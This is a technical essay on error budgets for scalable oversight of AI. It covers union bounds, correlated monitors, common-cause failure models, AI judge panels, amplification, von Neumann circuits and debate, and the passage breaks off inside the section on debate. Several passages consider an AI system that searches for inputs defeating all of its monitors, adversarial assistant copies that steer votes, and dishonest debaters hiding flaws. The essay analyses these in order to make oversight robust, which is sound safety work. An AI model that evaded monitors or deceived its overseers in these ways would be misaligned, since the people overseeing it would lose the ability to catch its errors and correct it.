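# Error budgets for chains of high-probability checks in scalable oversight

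## What probability theory guarantees with and without independence

Scalable oversight is a family of methods that let people supervise AI work they cannot check in full. Many of these methods break one large judgement into many small ones, so the overseer has to decide how much error to allow in each. A check is one step at which a person or a model accepts or rejects a claim, an answer or an action. The error budget is the total failure probability allowed for the process, divided among its checks. How to divide it depends on how the checks connect. Checks are in series if a single failure ruins the result, as when a conclusion rests on a hundred subclaims that must all hold. They are in parallel if the result fails only when every check fails, as when any one of three monitors can stop an action. Failures are independent when one check's failure doesn't change the probability that the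 others fail. Whether failures are independent matters little for checks in series but a great deal for checks in parallel.

### Checks in series

Write ε₁, ε₂, …, εₙ for the failure chances of n checks in series. The union bound, or Boole's inequality, is

P(at least one check fails) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.

The reason is a matter of counting. Adding up the individual chances counts a run with two failures twice and a run with three failures three times, so the sum can overshoot the true figure but never undershoot it. Nothing about how the checks relate to one another enters the argument. If the failures happen to be independent, the chances of success multiply, which gives an exact formula:

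P(at least one check fails) = 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ).

If only the individual failure rates εᵢ are known, the chance of at least one failure is no smaller than the largest εᵢ and no larger than the sum of the rates (or 1, if the sum exceeds 1). These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. The chance equals the largest εᵢ when the weakest check fails whenever any other does, and it equals the sum when no two checks ever fail in the same run.

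If 100 checks each fail 0.1% of the time, the union bound limits the probability that at least one fails to 10%. If the checks are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If they all fail together or not at all, it is 0.1%. A designer who wrongly assumes independence therefore understates the risk by at most half a percentage point, but may overstate it almost a hundredfold. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) make the same observation in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* about safety layers that run on one language model and must all hold. If the layers' failures tend to coincide, assuming independence overstates the overall risk.

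The small gap between 9.5% and 10% is an example of a general limit on how much dependence can matter. If the individual failure chances add up to s, independent checks produce at least one failure with probability at least 1 − e^(−s). The ratio of the union bound, capped at 1, to this value is largest at s = 1, where it is about 1.58. So for any number of checks in series, with any mix of failure rates, the worst kind of dependence raises the chance of at least one failure above the independent figure by a factor of at most about 1.58.

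With 1,000 checks that each have a 0.1% error rate, the union bound on the chance of at least one error is 100%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%. If the checks are independent, the chance is 63%, which is hardly more useful to an overseer. A decomposition with ten subclaims under every claim reaches 1,000 checks at its third level. Either way, the remedy is to make each check more reliable. Suppose the whole process may fail 1% of the time. By the union bound, an error rate of 0.001% per check is low enough. Proving that the checks are independent would raise the allowed rate only to 0.001005%, too small a gain to justify the effort.

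The error budget need not be divided equally among the checks. A 10% budget covers a hundred checks with error rates of 0.1% each, but it also covers ninety easy checks at 0.01% and ten hard ones at 0.9%, which add up to 9.9%. Designers can therefore allow higher error rates on the checks where errors are hardest to remove.

### Checks in parallel

Suppose three monitors each miss 5% of harmful actions, meaning they wrongly accept them. If the misses are independent, a harmful action passes all three with probability 0.05³, or 0.0125%. Without independence, the Fréchet limits still apply, though they are different for joint failure than for series. The probability that all n checks fail is at most the smallest individual failure rate and at least the sum of the rates minus (n − 1), or zero if that number is negative. For these monitors, the limits are 0% and 5%, and the probability reaches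 5% when all three miss the same actions.

So independence accounts for a factor of 400 in the final figure, and each further layer with a 5% miss rate multiplies that factor by 20. Someone who knows only the three miss rates cannot prove that the second and third monitors catch anything the first one misses.

The same system can contain both arrangements. If any of three monitors can block an action, misses combine in parallel, because a harmful action gets through only if all three miss it. False alarms combine in series, because one is enough to block a harmless action. If each monitor raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless actions, the three together block at most 6% of them, and 5.9% if the false alarms are independent. Misses and false alarms therefore need separate budgets, and only the miss budget here depends on how the monitors' failures are related.

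The joint miss rate of three monitors is the product of three rates: the first monitor's miss rate, the second's miss rate on the actions the first missed, and the third's on the actions both missed. If those rates are 5%, 30% and 50%, the joint miss rate is 0.75%. This is sixty times what it would be if three monitors with 5% miss rates were independent, even though each monitor on its own might still miss only 5%. Conditional rates are harder to measure than unconditional ones because fewer test actions reach each later monitor. Of 10,000 harmful test actions, 500 pass the first monitor. If the monitors are independent, 25 of those pass the second, so the estimate of the third rate rests on only 25 cases.

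Monitors that share no code, data or communication can still fail together if some harmful actions are harder to spot than others. Suppose all three monitors always catch the nine in ten harmful actions that are obvious, and each independently misses half of the remaining tenth. Each monitor's average miss rate is 5%, as before. But all three miss a hard action with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, and since a tenth of the actions are hard, the joint miss rate is 1.25%. That is a hundred times the 0.0125% found by multiplying the average rates, even though the monitors are independent on any given action. Multiplying average rates is correct only if every action is equally hard for the monitors, or if the actions one monitor tends to miss are unrelated to those another tends to miss.

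### The common-cause model

Reliability engineers met this problem in nuclear plants, where three backup pumps are of little use if one flood stops them all. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, traces the first guideline on modelling them to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

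The simplest model has one parameter, β, the beta factor, which is the fraction of each component's failures that comes from a cause common to all the components. The model splits a layer's miss rate q into two parts. A part βq comes from a shared cause that makes every layer miss at once. The other part, (1 − β)q, belongs to the layer alone and is independent of the rest. For n layers the joint miss rate is then close to

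βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

With three layers, q = 5% and β = 10%, the shared term is 0.5% and the private term is 0.045³, or about 0.009%. The chance that all three layers fail is therefore roughly 0.51%, some 40 times the 0.0125% expected under independence, even though 90% of each layer's failures are not shared with the others.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Joint miss rate, three layers at 5% | Joint miss rate, five layers at 5% |
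|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0125% | 0.00003% |
| 0.1% | 0.017% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 0.062% | 0.050% |
| 10% | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

In the table, two extra layers barely reduce the failure probability once β is above about 1%. Each added layer shrinks the private term but leaves the shared term unchanged, so the failure probability of the whole stack cannot fall below βq. Reducing the shared fraction from 10% to 1% helps far more than adding layers. Even a very small shared fraction can invalidate the independent calculation. The shared term equals the whole independent figure when β = qⁿ⁻¹, which is 0.25% for three layers at 5% and about six in a million for five. Multiplying the failure rates of five layers therefore assumes that practically none of their failures has a common source, and few test programmes could support that assumption.

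A β of 10% is well inside the range that engineers use for equipment they know. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) gives a scoring method for digital control systems in nuclear plants. Analysts grade a system on eight factors, add the points and divide by 51,000 to get β. The result ranges from 0.001 for the strongest defences to 0.3 for the weakest. For AI monitors that share a language model or training data, β would have to be measured separately. Unlike a flood that stops several pumps, a system trying to get past its monitors may search for inputs that defeat all of them. The β that matters is then the shared fraction of failures on the inputs it chooses, which can be much larger than the fraction on ordinary inputs.

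A model with a single parameter also has to assume that a shared cause strikes all the layers or none. The alpha-factor model can represent a fault common to only two of three monitors, because its parameter αⱼ is the fraction of failures that involve exactly j components. However, it has more parameters to estimate, and the events that inform them are rarer. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that analysts usually have a lot of information about the total failure rate of one component and very little about the alphas.

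### When each step depends on the ones before

The union bound as stated above takes the checks as a fixed list. In many oversight schemes there is no such list. The answer to one subquestion determines which subquestion comes next, and an early slip can make everything after it harder. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, prove a version of the bound for that case. Their setting is a procedure that builds a solution in at most L steps. At each step a language model proposes several candidate moves, critics throw some out, and a comparator votes on the surviving pairs. Their Lemma 1, an adaptive union bound, holds for any process with this step-by-step shape:

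*If, at every point the process can reach without an error so far, the chance of an error at the next step, given the whole history, is at most ε, then the process fails with probability at most Lε.*

To prove the Lε bound, let Bₜ be the event that the process reaches step t without an earlier error and then errs there. If the process fails, some error came first, so at least one of B₁, …, B_L occurred. By the union bound, the failure probability is at most P(B₁) + … + P(B_L). Each P(Bₜ) is the sum of P(h) × P(error at t | h) over all error-free histories h that reach step t. Each conditional probability is at most ε, and the probabilities P(h) sum to at most 1, so P(Bₜ) ≤ ε. The failure probability is therefore at most Lε.

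The proof does not require errors at different steps to be independent. The state at step t, the available candidates and the error rate may all depend on the past in any way. What happens after the first error does not matter, because the process has already failed.

The premise gives a slightly tighter bound than Lε. If the chance of getting through the next step is at least 1 − ε after every error-free history, then the chance of getting through all L steps is at least (1 − ε)ᴸ, the product of the conditional bounds. For 1,000 steps at 0.1%, the failure probability is at most 63%, the same number that independence gave. This bound does not require independence because the premise limits the error rate at every reachable state.

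An average error rate from a test set does not establish that premise. A checker could have an average error rate of 0.1% because it always fails on one kind of question, which makes up 0.1% of the test set. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the process may produce that kind more often than the test set does, and an opponent who chooses the questions can ask one immediately. The checker is certain to fail on the first such question.

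In its general form, the lemma bounds the failure probability by the expected sum of the per-step error rates along the path the process takes. An average error rate is therefore enough if it weights states by how often the process visits them. A test set, however, samples other states, or the same ones in other proportions. If every kind of question is at most k times as common in the process as in the test set, the average error per step is at most k times the measured one. With k = 100, a measured error rate of 0.1% could mean 10% per step, and the bound would then reach 100% after ten steps.

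Independence is not needed between steps, but it is needed within each one. Sunkaraneni and colleagues reduce the error of a single step by repeating the comparison and taking a majority vote. Suppose the comparator prefers the better of two candidates with probability 60%. With v independent votes, the chance that the better candidate fails to win the majority is at most e^(−0.02v), so about 350 votes bring it down to 0.1%. This calculation has the parallel structure, in which safety depends on many votes not going wrong together, and the theorem assumes that the votes are independent. If the comparator makes a systematic error that recurs whenever the same kind of question comes up, 350 votes are no more reliable than one.

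The same paper gives the corresponding limit for proposals. Suppose the chance that a proposal is useful varies from case to case, and let B, the blind spot, be the probability of a case where that chance is zero. As the number of proposals grows, the probability that none is useful falls toward B. By the lemma, a blind spot of 0.1% per step leaves an error bound of 10% over 100 steps, however many proposals or votes each step has. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, eight attempts by the small model GPT-5.4 nano included a correct patch for 79.0% of tasks, and sixteen attempts did so for 79.2%. This plateau is consistent with a blind spot, but sixteen attempts are too few to distinguish tasks the model cannot solve from tasks it has a very small chance of solving.

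### The effective number of votes

Panels fall between series and parallel, since an average or a majority goes wrong when enough members do. A common summary of how much a panel is worth comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it for samples of people who resemble their neighbours. Let n judges score an item, each with an error of variance σ², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. The variance of their average is

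(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The first term in the square bracket comes from the n individual variances, and the second from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. An average of m independent judges would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

As n grows, this number approaches 1/r and never passes it. Even a correlation of 0.01 caps any panel at the equivalent of 100 independent votes. At that correlation, 100 judges are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, 1,000 to about 91, and 10,000 to about 99. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) derives the same formula for panels of language models that score answers, and concludes that judges beyond about 1/r add almost nothing. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes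 the panel equivalent to about two independent judges.

The formula for the effective number covers only scatter around the truth, so an error budget based on that number alone misses any bias that all the judges share. If every judge scores persuasive nonsense two points too high, the average will also be two points too high, however many judges there are.

The effective number also describes only variance, whereas a budget needs the probability of a rare event. If 100 independent judges are each wrong 10% of the time, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for independent votes, puts the chance that at least half are wrong below e⁻³², about one in 79 trillion. For a larger, correlated panel whose effective number is also 100, if only the variance is known, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that this chance is at most 0.56%. That bound is hundreds of billions of times higher. The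 same problem appears in Acharya and colleagues' theorem. The chance that their guarantee fails shrinks exponentially with panel size when the judges are independent, but only in proportion to one over the effective size when they are correlated, and the effective size has a ceiling.

### What pairwise correlation leaves open

A parallel system fails only when all of its checks fail, and with three or more checks, pairwise correlations do not determine how often that happens. If the three monitors from the earlier example, which each miss 5% of harmful actions, are exactly uncorrelated in every pair, then any two of them both miss 0.25%. The chance that all three miss can still be anywhere from zero, if the third always catches what the other two miss, to 0.25%, if the third misses whenever the other two do. The upper figure is 20 times the 0.0125% expected if the three monitors were fully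 independent.

The gap is much wider for large panels. Two panels can both have judges who are each wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.01 between any two, and still fail at very different rates, even when both are so large that chance variation among members no longer matters. In the first, a rare common cause makes every judge wrong on about one item in 900, and on the other items each judge is wrong independently 9.9% of the time. A majority of this panel fails on about one item in 900. In the second, the share of judges who err varies smoothly around 10% because items differ mildly in difficulty, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. If that share follows a beta distribution, a standard bell-like curve for proportions, a majority fails on less than one item in a quadrillion. An analyst who had only the error rates and pairwise correlations could not tell these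 two panels apart.

Reliability engineers face the same ambiguity. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) calibrates 31 failure models to a common pairwise beta factor, and models that agree on every pair still differ in how many components fail together. The beta-factor model removes the ambiguity by assuming that any shared cause affects every component, so data on two components determine the result for all of them. In the earlier example with β = 10%, any two monitors both miss about 0.70% of harmful actions. Given only that rate, all three monitors could miss anywhere from zero to 0.70% of harmful actions together. The beta-factor model gives 0.51%, which is fairly cautious within that range but depends on its assumption about shared causes.

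Majority votes have a weak guarantee that holds however the voters' errors depend on one another. If the voters' average error rate is e, at least half of them can be wrong on at most a fraction 2e of the items, because otherwise the average would exceed e. With three voters, a wrong majority takes two, so the limit is 1.5e. Three voters who each err on 10% of items may therefore produce a wrong majority on up to 15% of items, which is more often than any one of them errs alone. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 2.8%. The 15% occurs when errors always come in pairs, with exactly two voters wrong.

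*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) states that a vote never errs if and only if fewer than half of the voters fail on each item. The paper calls this bookkeeping, but it identifies what to record, which is the number of checkers that failed on each item. The distribution of those counts gives the error of a vote and the joint miss rate of a parallel stack without calculating correlations. In the paper's pool of 30 coding agents from one model family, a majority failed on 23 of 55 tasks.

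## Proofs about amplification and the cost of depth

Amplification builds a stronger overseer out of weaker ones. A person or model splits a question too large to judge alone into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of an AI assistant, and combines the answers. Developers can then train a new assistant to produce the combined answer directly, and copies of it answer the subquestions in the next round. Each round adds a level to the reasoning behind an answer, which creates more places where errors can occur.

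### Losing reliability and winning it back

In October 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this procedure would ruin reliability unless a separate step restored it. Suppose an answer draws on ten copies of an assistant, each of which goes badly wrong 1% of the time. If the copies are in series, meaning that one bad copy is enough to spoil the answer, the answer is bad up to 10% of the time. A new assistant that learns to reproduce such answers starts the next round with a failure rate of up to 10%. If the rate grows tenfold each round, even an assistant that begins at one failure in a million has no guarantee left after six rounds.

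Christiano used "capability amplification" for the step that makes an assistant more able and "reliability amplification" for the step that makes it fail less often. In his model, each copy of the assistant has probability ε of being adversarial and is otherwise aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its overseers want. To reduce ε, the procedure draws three agents and lets them talk. Each agent proposes an action and votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

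If all three agents are aligned, the action is good. If two or three are adversarial, assume the worst. With independent draws this happens with probability close to 3ε². A single adversarial agent turns up with probability close to 3ε, and the outcome then depends on whether the two aligned agents can recognise a good proposal. Let f be the chance that the adversarial proposal wins against them. The failure rate of the vote is roughly

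3εf + 3ε².

If the agents cannot tell good proposals from bad ones, they choose at random, so f = 1/3 and the failure rate stays at about ε. If they can always tell, f = 0 and the failure rate falls to order ε². With ε = 1%, the vote then fails 0.03% of the time, compared with 0.32% if the bad proposal wins one contest in ten. Christiano expected the agents' judgement to be imperfect, so he thought a vote would more likely divide the failure rate by a constant than square it.

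A vote also costs capability, because agents who spend time criticising one another have less time for the task. Write R for the factor by which one round of reliability amplification divides the failure rate, and Δ for the capability it costs. Write R′ for the factor by which one round of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate, and Δ′ for the capability it adds. Christiano's condition for gaining on both counts is

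Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

In words, the capability gained per unit of reliability given up must exceed the capability lost per unit of reliability regained. Reliability is on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. The condition follows from a schedule with m rounds of capability amplification and n rounds of reliability amplification. The failure rate must not grow, so n log R ≥ m log R′. Capability must grow, so mΔ′ > nΔ. Some choice of m and n satisfies both exactly when the condition holds. If consulting ten copies multiplies failures by ten and a vote divides them by three, each capability round needs about 2.1 votes to offset the added failures. Each capability round must therefore add more than about 2.1 times the capability that one vote loses.

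Squaring the failure rate would make the condition much easier to meet, because R then grows as ε shrinks. Suppose a vote takes ε to 3ε², and recovering the capability lost in the vote takes three rounds of amplification, each of which multiplies the failure rate by ten. One full cycle then takes ε to 3,000ε², which is an improvement for any ε below 1/3,000, and the improvement grows with every cycle. If a vote only divides the failure rate by a constant, a low starting rate does not help meet the condition. Christiano thought the condition plausible but far from certain, and noted that errors by the human judge and by the training method limit how low ε can go regardless.

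Errors do less damage when the overseer's judgement serves as a reward rather than an example to imitate. If the overseer misjudges any given action 1% of the time, that action's average reward shifts by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an assistant that maximises reward will still avoid actions much worse than the alternatives. This protection weakens if capability amplification raises the overseer's error rate each round.

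### What the vote assumes

Fault-tolerant computers run a calculation three times and take the majority result. This works because the calculation has one right result, so all the copies that work correctly agree. An overseer's question may have many acceptable answers. Christiano gives the example of an assistant that picks at random among 100 answers, 99 of them good and one bad. If agents with different good answers cannot agree on one of them, voting cannot distinguish the bad answer from the others, and by symmetry it wins 1% of the time regardless of how many agents vote.

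Sequences of decisions are a further difficulty because three agents may each have a sound plan for a long task but propose different first steps. Choosing one step commits the group to the plan of the agent that proposed it. If that agent later fails, the others cannot continue, because only it knew the plan. The agents would have to build a shared plan that any of them could continue. Christiano thought it would also be enough if any two agents could build a shared plan, provided the third could arbitrate when one of them later failed.

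The agents must also be about equally capable. Even if the two aligned agents always reject the adversary's proposal, the adversary can sway the choice between their own proposals. They can resist by favouring the better proposal if they can tell which one it is, but a much more capable adversary can steer them towards an action with a flaw that neither can detect. If one such adversary is always enough to cause a failure, the vote raises the failure rate from 1% to almost 3%.

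### Questions on which failure is likely

Christiano's model of the vote assumes that the chance of failure is the same for every question. If it varies, voting can raise the failure rate on the questions where the assistant is least reliable. If an assistant is wrong 90% of the time on a question, a majority of three is wrong 97% of the time. Suppose the assistant fails this often on one question in a hundred and 0.1% of the time on the others, for an average of 1%. A majority of three lowers the average to 0.97%, but larger majorities push it back towards 1%, because they are almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the hard ones.

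Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem, security amplification. Reliability amplification is meant to reduce random failures, while security amplification is meant to make inputs that are likely to cause failure harder to find. Christiano proposed measuring security by the work an attacker must do to find such an input, and wanted each round to multiply that work. This measure suits an opponent who searches for weaknesses, but it doesn't fit directly into an error budget. To turn it into a probability, a designer must first specify how much work the opponent can do.

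The proposed method, meta-execution, keeps every individual agent from seeing a whole input. Suppose an assistant fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. Under meta-execution, one agent handles one word, another handles the relation between two words, and a third works with a description of the sentence's meaning. An attacker then has to create a situation in which the agents are likely to produce the phrase themselves, because sending it no longer works. The agents may behave partly at random to prevent this. According to Christiano's follow-up, *universality and security amplification*, a proof would have to show that all queries below some level of complexity are safe, and that a group stays corrigible, or open to correction, if every member does.

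Nobody has supplied that proof. Christiano described a possible obstruction in which an argument misleads an agent, then misleads it again when it reviews its own reasoning, and so on at every further level of review. Meta-execution also does not fix weaknesses that come from the training method rather than the human. Christiano later added that meta-execution could not work on its own, though the general approach still seemed plausible. An error budget for amplification therefore has to include the hard questions at their full failure rate.

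### Reliable circuits from unreliable parts

In *Probabilistic Logics* (1956), John von Neumann solved a similar problem for machines. His basic part has three input lines and outputs the value that most of them carry, but it malfunctions with probability ε. If each input is wrong with probability at most x, the output is wrong with probability at most ε + 3x. By this union bound, the error can more than triple at each level. If the input errors are independent and all three lines should carry the same value, the bound improves to ε + 3x², because two inputs must be wrong for a working part to output the wrong value. With ε = 0.1% and x = 1%, the two bounds are 3.1% and 0.13%.

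Repeated votes of the favourable kind hold the error at roughly ε + 3ε² at any circuit depth, provided ε is below 1/6. Above that threshold, the error drifts towards 50%, where the output carries no information. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, gives a formula for the threshold with larger votes, under which a five-input vote tolerates parts that fail up to 23% of the time. Sun also sets out a limit, due to Evans and Schulman, that applies to every possible design. Parts with three inputs cannot reliably compute functions of many variables if they fail more than about 21% of the time. Below that rate, a reliable circuit must still be deeper than one with perfect parts. For large circuits, the formula requires about 4% more depth when parts fail 1% of the time, and 68% more at a 10% failure rate.

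Von Neumann's first full construction needs ε below 0.73% and triples the number of parts for each level of depth, so a circuit 160 levels deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts. Its output is never more reliable than its last part, just as an amplified overseer whose final judgement is made by one person is never more reliable than that person. A second construction, multiplexing, avoids both problems by carrying each message on a bundle of lines. A bundle means yes if at least 93% of its lines are active and no if at most 7% are, and extra parts after each operation push it back towards one of these extremes. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, an operation on bundles of 1,000 lines malfunctions about 3% of the time, and one on bundles of 10,000 lines about three times in ten billion. To choose the bundle size, von Neumann divided the total error allowed by the number of operations, which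 is an error budget based on the union bound. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) states more generally that a circuit with N parts grows to a size of order N log N.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves a bound with the same logarithm for a chain of n dependent calls to a language model, with several samples and a vote at each step. If the number of possible wrong answers is fixed, the number of votes per step need only grow in proportion to log(n/δ) to keep the total failure probability below δ. The theorem requires independent samples, and at every step the right answer must be more likely than each wrong one by a fixed margin.

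Overseers cannot assume that von Neumann's conditions hold. He gave every part the same chance of failure whatever its inputs, which he called unrealistic even for circuits. An assistant's chance of failure can differ greatly from one question to the next, and redundancy does not correct errors that depend on the question. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) proves for one family of artificial neural networks that running many copies of each unit does not increase the tolerance to systematic errors. Von Neumann also assumed that parts malfunction independently, and he shuffled the lines between operations to keep errors from becoming correlated. New samples from one model vary randomly but share what the model learned in training, so their errors can still be correlated.

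Each line in a circuit has one right value, and its parts do not fail adversarially. The circuit's design is also correct, since von Neumann started from a network that would compute the right function if every part were perfect. Amplification has no such correct design to start from. Clerks who each follow their instructions faithfully can together carry out a harmful plan that none of them understands, and a budget that counts only local mistakes would record no errors.

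### Recursion with a check at every node

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, works out the effect of depth on a tree of subquestions. Each node of the tree is one question, and its answer depends on the answers of the b nodes below it. Without checks, a node is right only if all b answers are right and the step that combines them also succeeds. If c is the chance that the combining step succeeds and s(d) is the chance that a tree of depth d gives the right answer, then with independent errors

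s(d) = c × s(d − 1)ᵇ.

If each node has three subquestions, bottom-level answers are right 55% of the time, and the combining step succeeds 90% of the time, the tree is right 15% of the time at depth one, 0.3% at depth two, and less than one time in ten million at depth three.

The remedy is to check each answer before passing it upwards. Aksu's theorem states:

*If each of N nodes, given right inputs, errs with probability at most η after checking, then the whole tree is right with probability at least 1 − Nη.*

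To prove this, suppose the final answer is wrong. We can trace wrong answers down the tree until we reach a node that made its own error, meaning its answer was wrong though all its inputs were right. Such a node must exist because the bottom nodes take no answers from below. By the union bound, the probability that at least one node makes its own error is at most Nη, as in the lemma of Sunkaraneni and colleagues for a chain of steps.

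The only difficulty is getting each node's error down to η, which Aksu does with checks called gates. If a gate accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, passing it multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 80/20 = 4. Aksu writes Λ for this ratio. By Bayes' rule, passing k such gates multiplies the odds by Λᵏ if the gates are conditionally independent, meaning that within the right answers and within the wrong answers, passing one gate does not change an answer's chance of passing another.

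A tree with three subquestions per node and depth four has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 nodes, so a total error budget of 1% allows each node about 0.0083%. If answers start out right 55% of the time, six gates with Λ = 4 reduce the error to 0.02%, which is still too high, so each node needs seven, which reduce it to 0.005%. Because of false alarms, a right answer passes all seven gates only 21% of the time. A node therefore needs about nine attempts on average, and the whole tree needs more than a thousand.

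Aksu concludes that recursion can stay reliable at any depth if and only if Λ is above 1, but the proof needs more gates as the tree grows. Seven of these gates can support at most 200 nodes within the 1% budget, and one more level brings the tree to 364. The designer must then find an eighth gate whose misses are unrelated to those of the other seven. Aksu acknowledges that conditional independence is an idealisation and that the theory of partly correlated gates remains open.

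Testing for this independence would take about 1.6 million wrong answers to observe a hundred at the seventh gate, since only one in 15,625 should reach it if the gates are independent. Small departures from independence also matter. Suppose all the gates accept the same 1% of wrong answers, while each still misses 20% overall. Four gates then leave an error of 2.2%, seven leave 3.8%, and no number of gates brings it near 0.0083%. The error rises from four gates to seven because each additional gate rejects a fifth of the remaining right answers but none of the wrong answers that every gate accepts.

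Λ must also stay high when the system that proposes answers searches for ones that will pass. Aksu shows that if the system can find wrong answers that a gate accepts as readily as right ones, the gate's effective Λ is 1 and the gate adds nothing. A sound proof checker meets this requirement for formal mathematics, since it rejects invalid proofs no matter who wrote them. For a judge that learned its standards from data, the requirement is an assumption. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that taking a majority vote over independent runs makes a suitable verifier more reliable, but adds that a learned judge needs evidence other than repeated agreement to show that it can distinguish right from wrong.

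A check that triggers a correction can lower reliability. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) models a checker that flags steps for repair. The checker helps only if the repairs fix wrong steps more often than they break right ones. Suppose a checker catches 80% of wrong steps and repair fixes half of those, but it also flags 5% of right steps and repair breaks a tenth of those. This checker would raise a step accuracy of 95% to 96.5%, but lower one of 99% to 98.9%. A checker that is useful early in development can therefore become harmful as steps approach the reliability that a deep tree needs.

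### A tree of 121 nodes

Votes can replace gates in the same tree. Suppose a single judgement at each node is wrong 1% of the time when its inputs are right, and any wrong node ruins the final answer. With one judgement per node and independent errors, the tree fails 70% of the time. Meeting the 1% budget by the union bound again requires reducing each node's error rate to about 0.0083%.

If the votes at a node err independently, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time. Over 121 nodes this adds up to 3.6%, which exceeds the budget. A majority of five is wrong about 0.001% of the time, for a total of 0.12%, but requires 605 judgements instead of 121. Since five votes leave much of the budget unused, the 27 nodes on the level just above the bottom could use three votes each. This would save 54 judgements and raise the total error to 0.90%.

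Now suppose that one error in a hundred comes from a cause that misleads every voter at a node, as in the common-cause model. This shared error is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, per node, and extra votes do not reduce it. Over 121 nodes it adds up to 1.21%, or 1.20% if different nodes fail independently. No number of votes can then meet the budget unless shared errors at different nodes tend to occur in the same runs.

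The table repeats the calculation for other depths, with three subquestions per node, a 1% error rate for a single vote and a total budget of 1%. The last column gives the largest fraction of errors that voters can share before the budget becomes impossible to meet.

| Depth | Nodes | Error allowed per node | Votes per node, if independent | Largest shared fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 0.077% | 3 | 7.7% |
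| 3 | 40 | 0.025% | 5 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 121 | 0.0083% | 5 | 0.83% |
| 5 | 364 | 0.0027% | 5 | 0.27% |
| 6 | 1,093 | 0.00091% | 7 | 0.091% |

Each new level of depth adds few votes, but it cuts the tolerable fraction of errors with a cause common to all the voters to about a third of its previous value. At depth six, that fraction must be below one in a thousand.

More votes do help with some shared difficulties. Aksu proves that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority tends to the probability of a situation in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If a hard question raises every voter's error rate to 40%, a majority of five is wrong 32% of the time, but a majority of 101 is wrong only about 2% of the time. The 0.01% floor in the 121-node tree comes from cases where every voter is wrong, so lowering it requires making those cases rarer. If each vote were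 wrong 0.5% of the time and the shared fraction stayed at 1%, five votes per node would bring the whole tree's error to 0.62%, which is within the budget.

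## Proofs about debate when one false step is hidden among many

In amplification, every node of the tree needs a check, so each check's share of the error budget shrinks as the tree grows. Debate avoids most of these checks by having an opponent search the tree. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a judge decides between them after examining a small part of the argument. If every false answer rests on a false step that the opponent can point to, the judge only has to check that step.

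### One path in place of a whole tree

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proved how far this can go in principle. They modelled the judge as an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question, and put no limit on the debaters' computing power. Their theorem states:

*For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer.*

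PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponential time. It is thought to be far larger than NP, the class of problems whose solutions a polynomial-time judge could check without a debate.

Suppose a debater, Alice, claims to know how many primes there are below 2⁶⁴. To defend the total, Alice must state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts is false, and the opponent, Bob, names it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until a single number is left. The judge checks 64 additions and tests one number for primality, although the full count covers 18 billion billion numbers. By the union bound, if each of these 65 checks fails at most 0.01% of the time, the judge errs at most 0.65%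 of the time.

This only works if Bob chooses correctly every time. If one half is false and Bob names the other, Alice can defend true claims from then on and win. If Bob picks the wrong half 1% of the time, independently in each round, he misses the lie in 47% of 64-round debates. If he guesses, his chance of reaching the false count can be as low as one in 2⁶⁴.

The theorem removes this risk by assuming unlimited computing power, which lets Bob count the primes in both halves. For numbers 200 bits long, the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which no real computer could finish. They state that debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and that only experiments can show where this holds.

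### A flaw that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described obfuscated arguments, for which that claim fails. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument has so many steps and so few flaws that neither knows where a flaw is.

Their example comes from cryptography. Let x be the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater can claim that x is prime by arguing that it has no prime factor below some number k and none above k. At least one of these statements is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could also factor x by asking the same question about smaller and smaller ranges.

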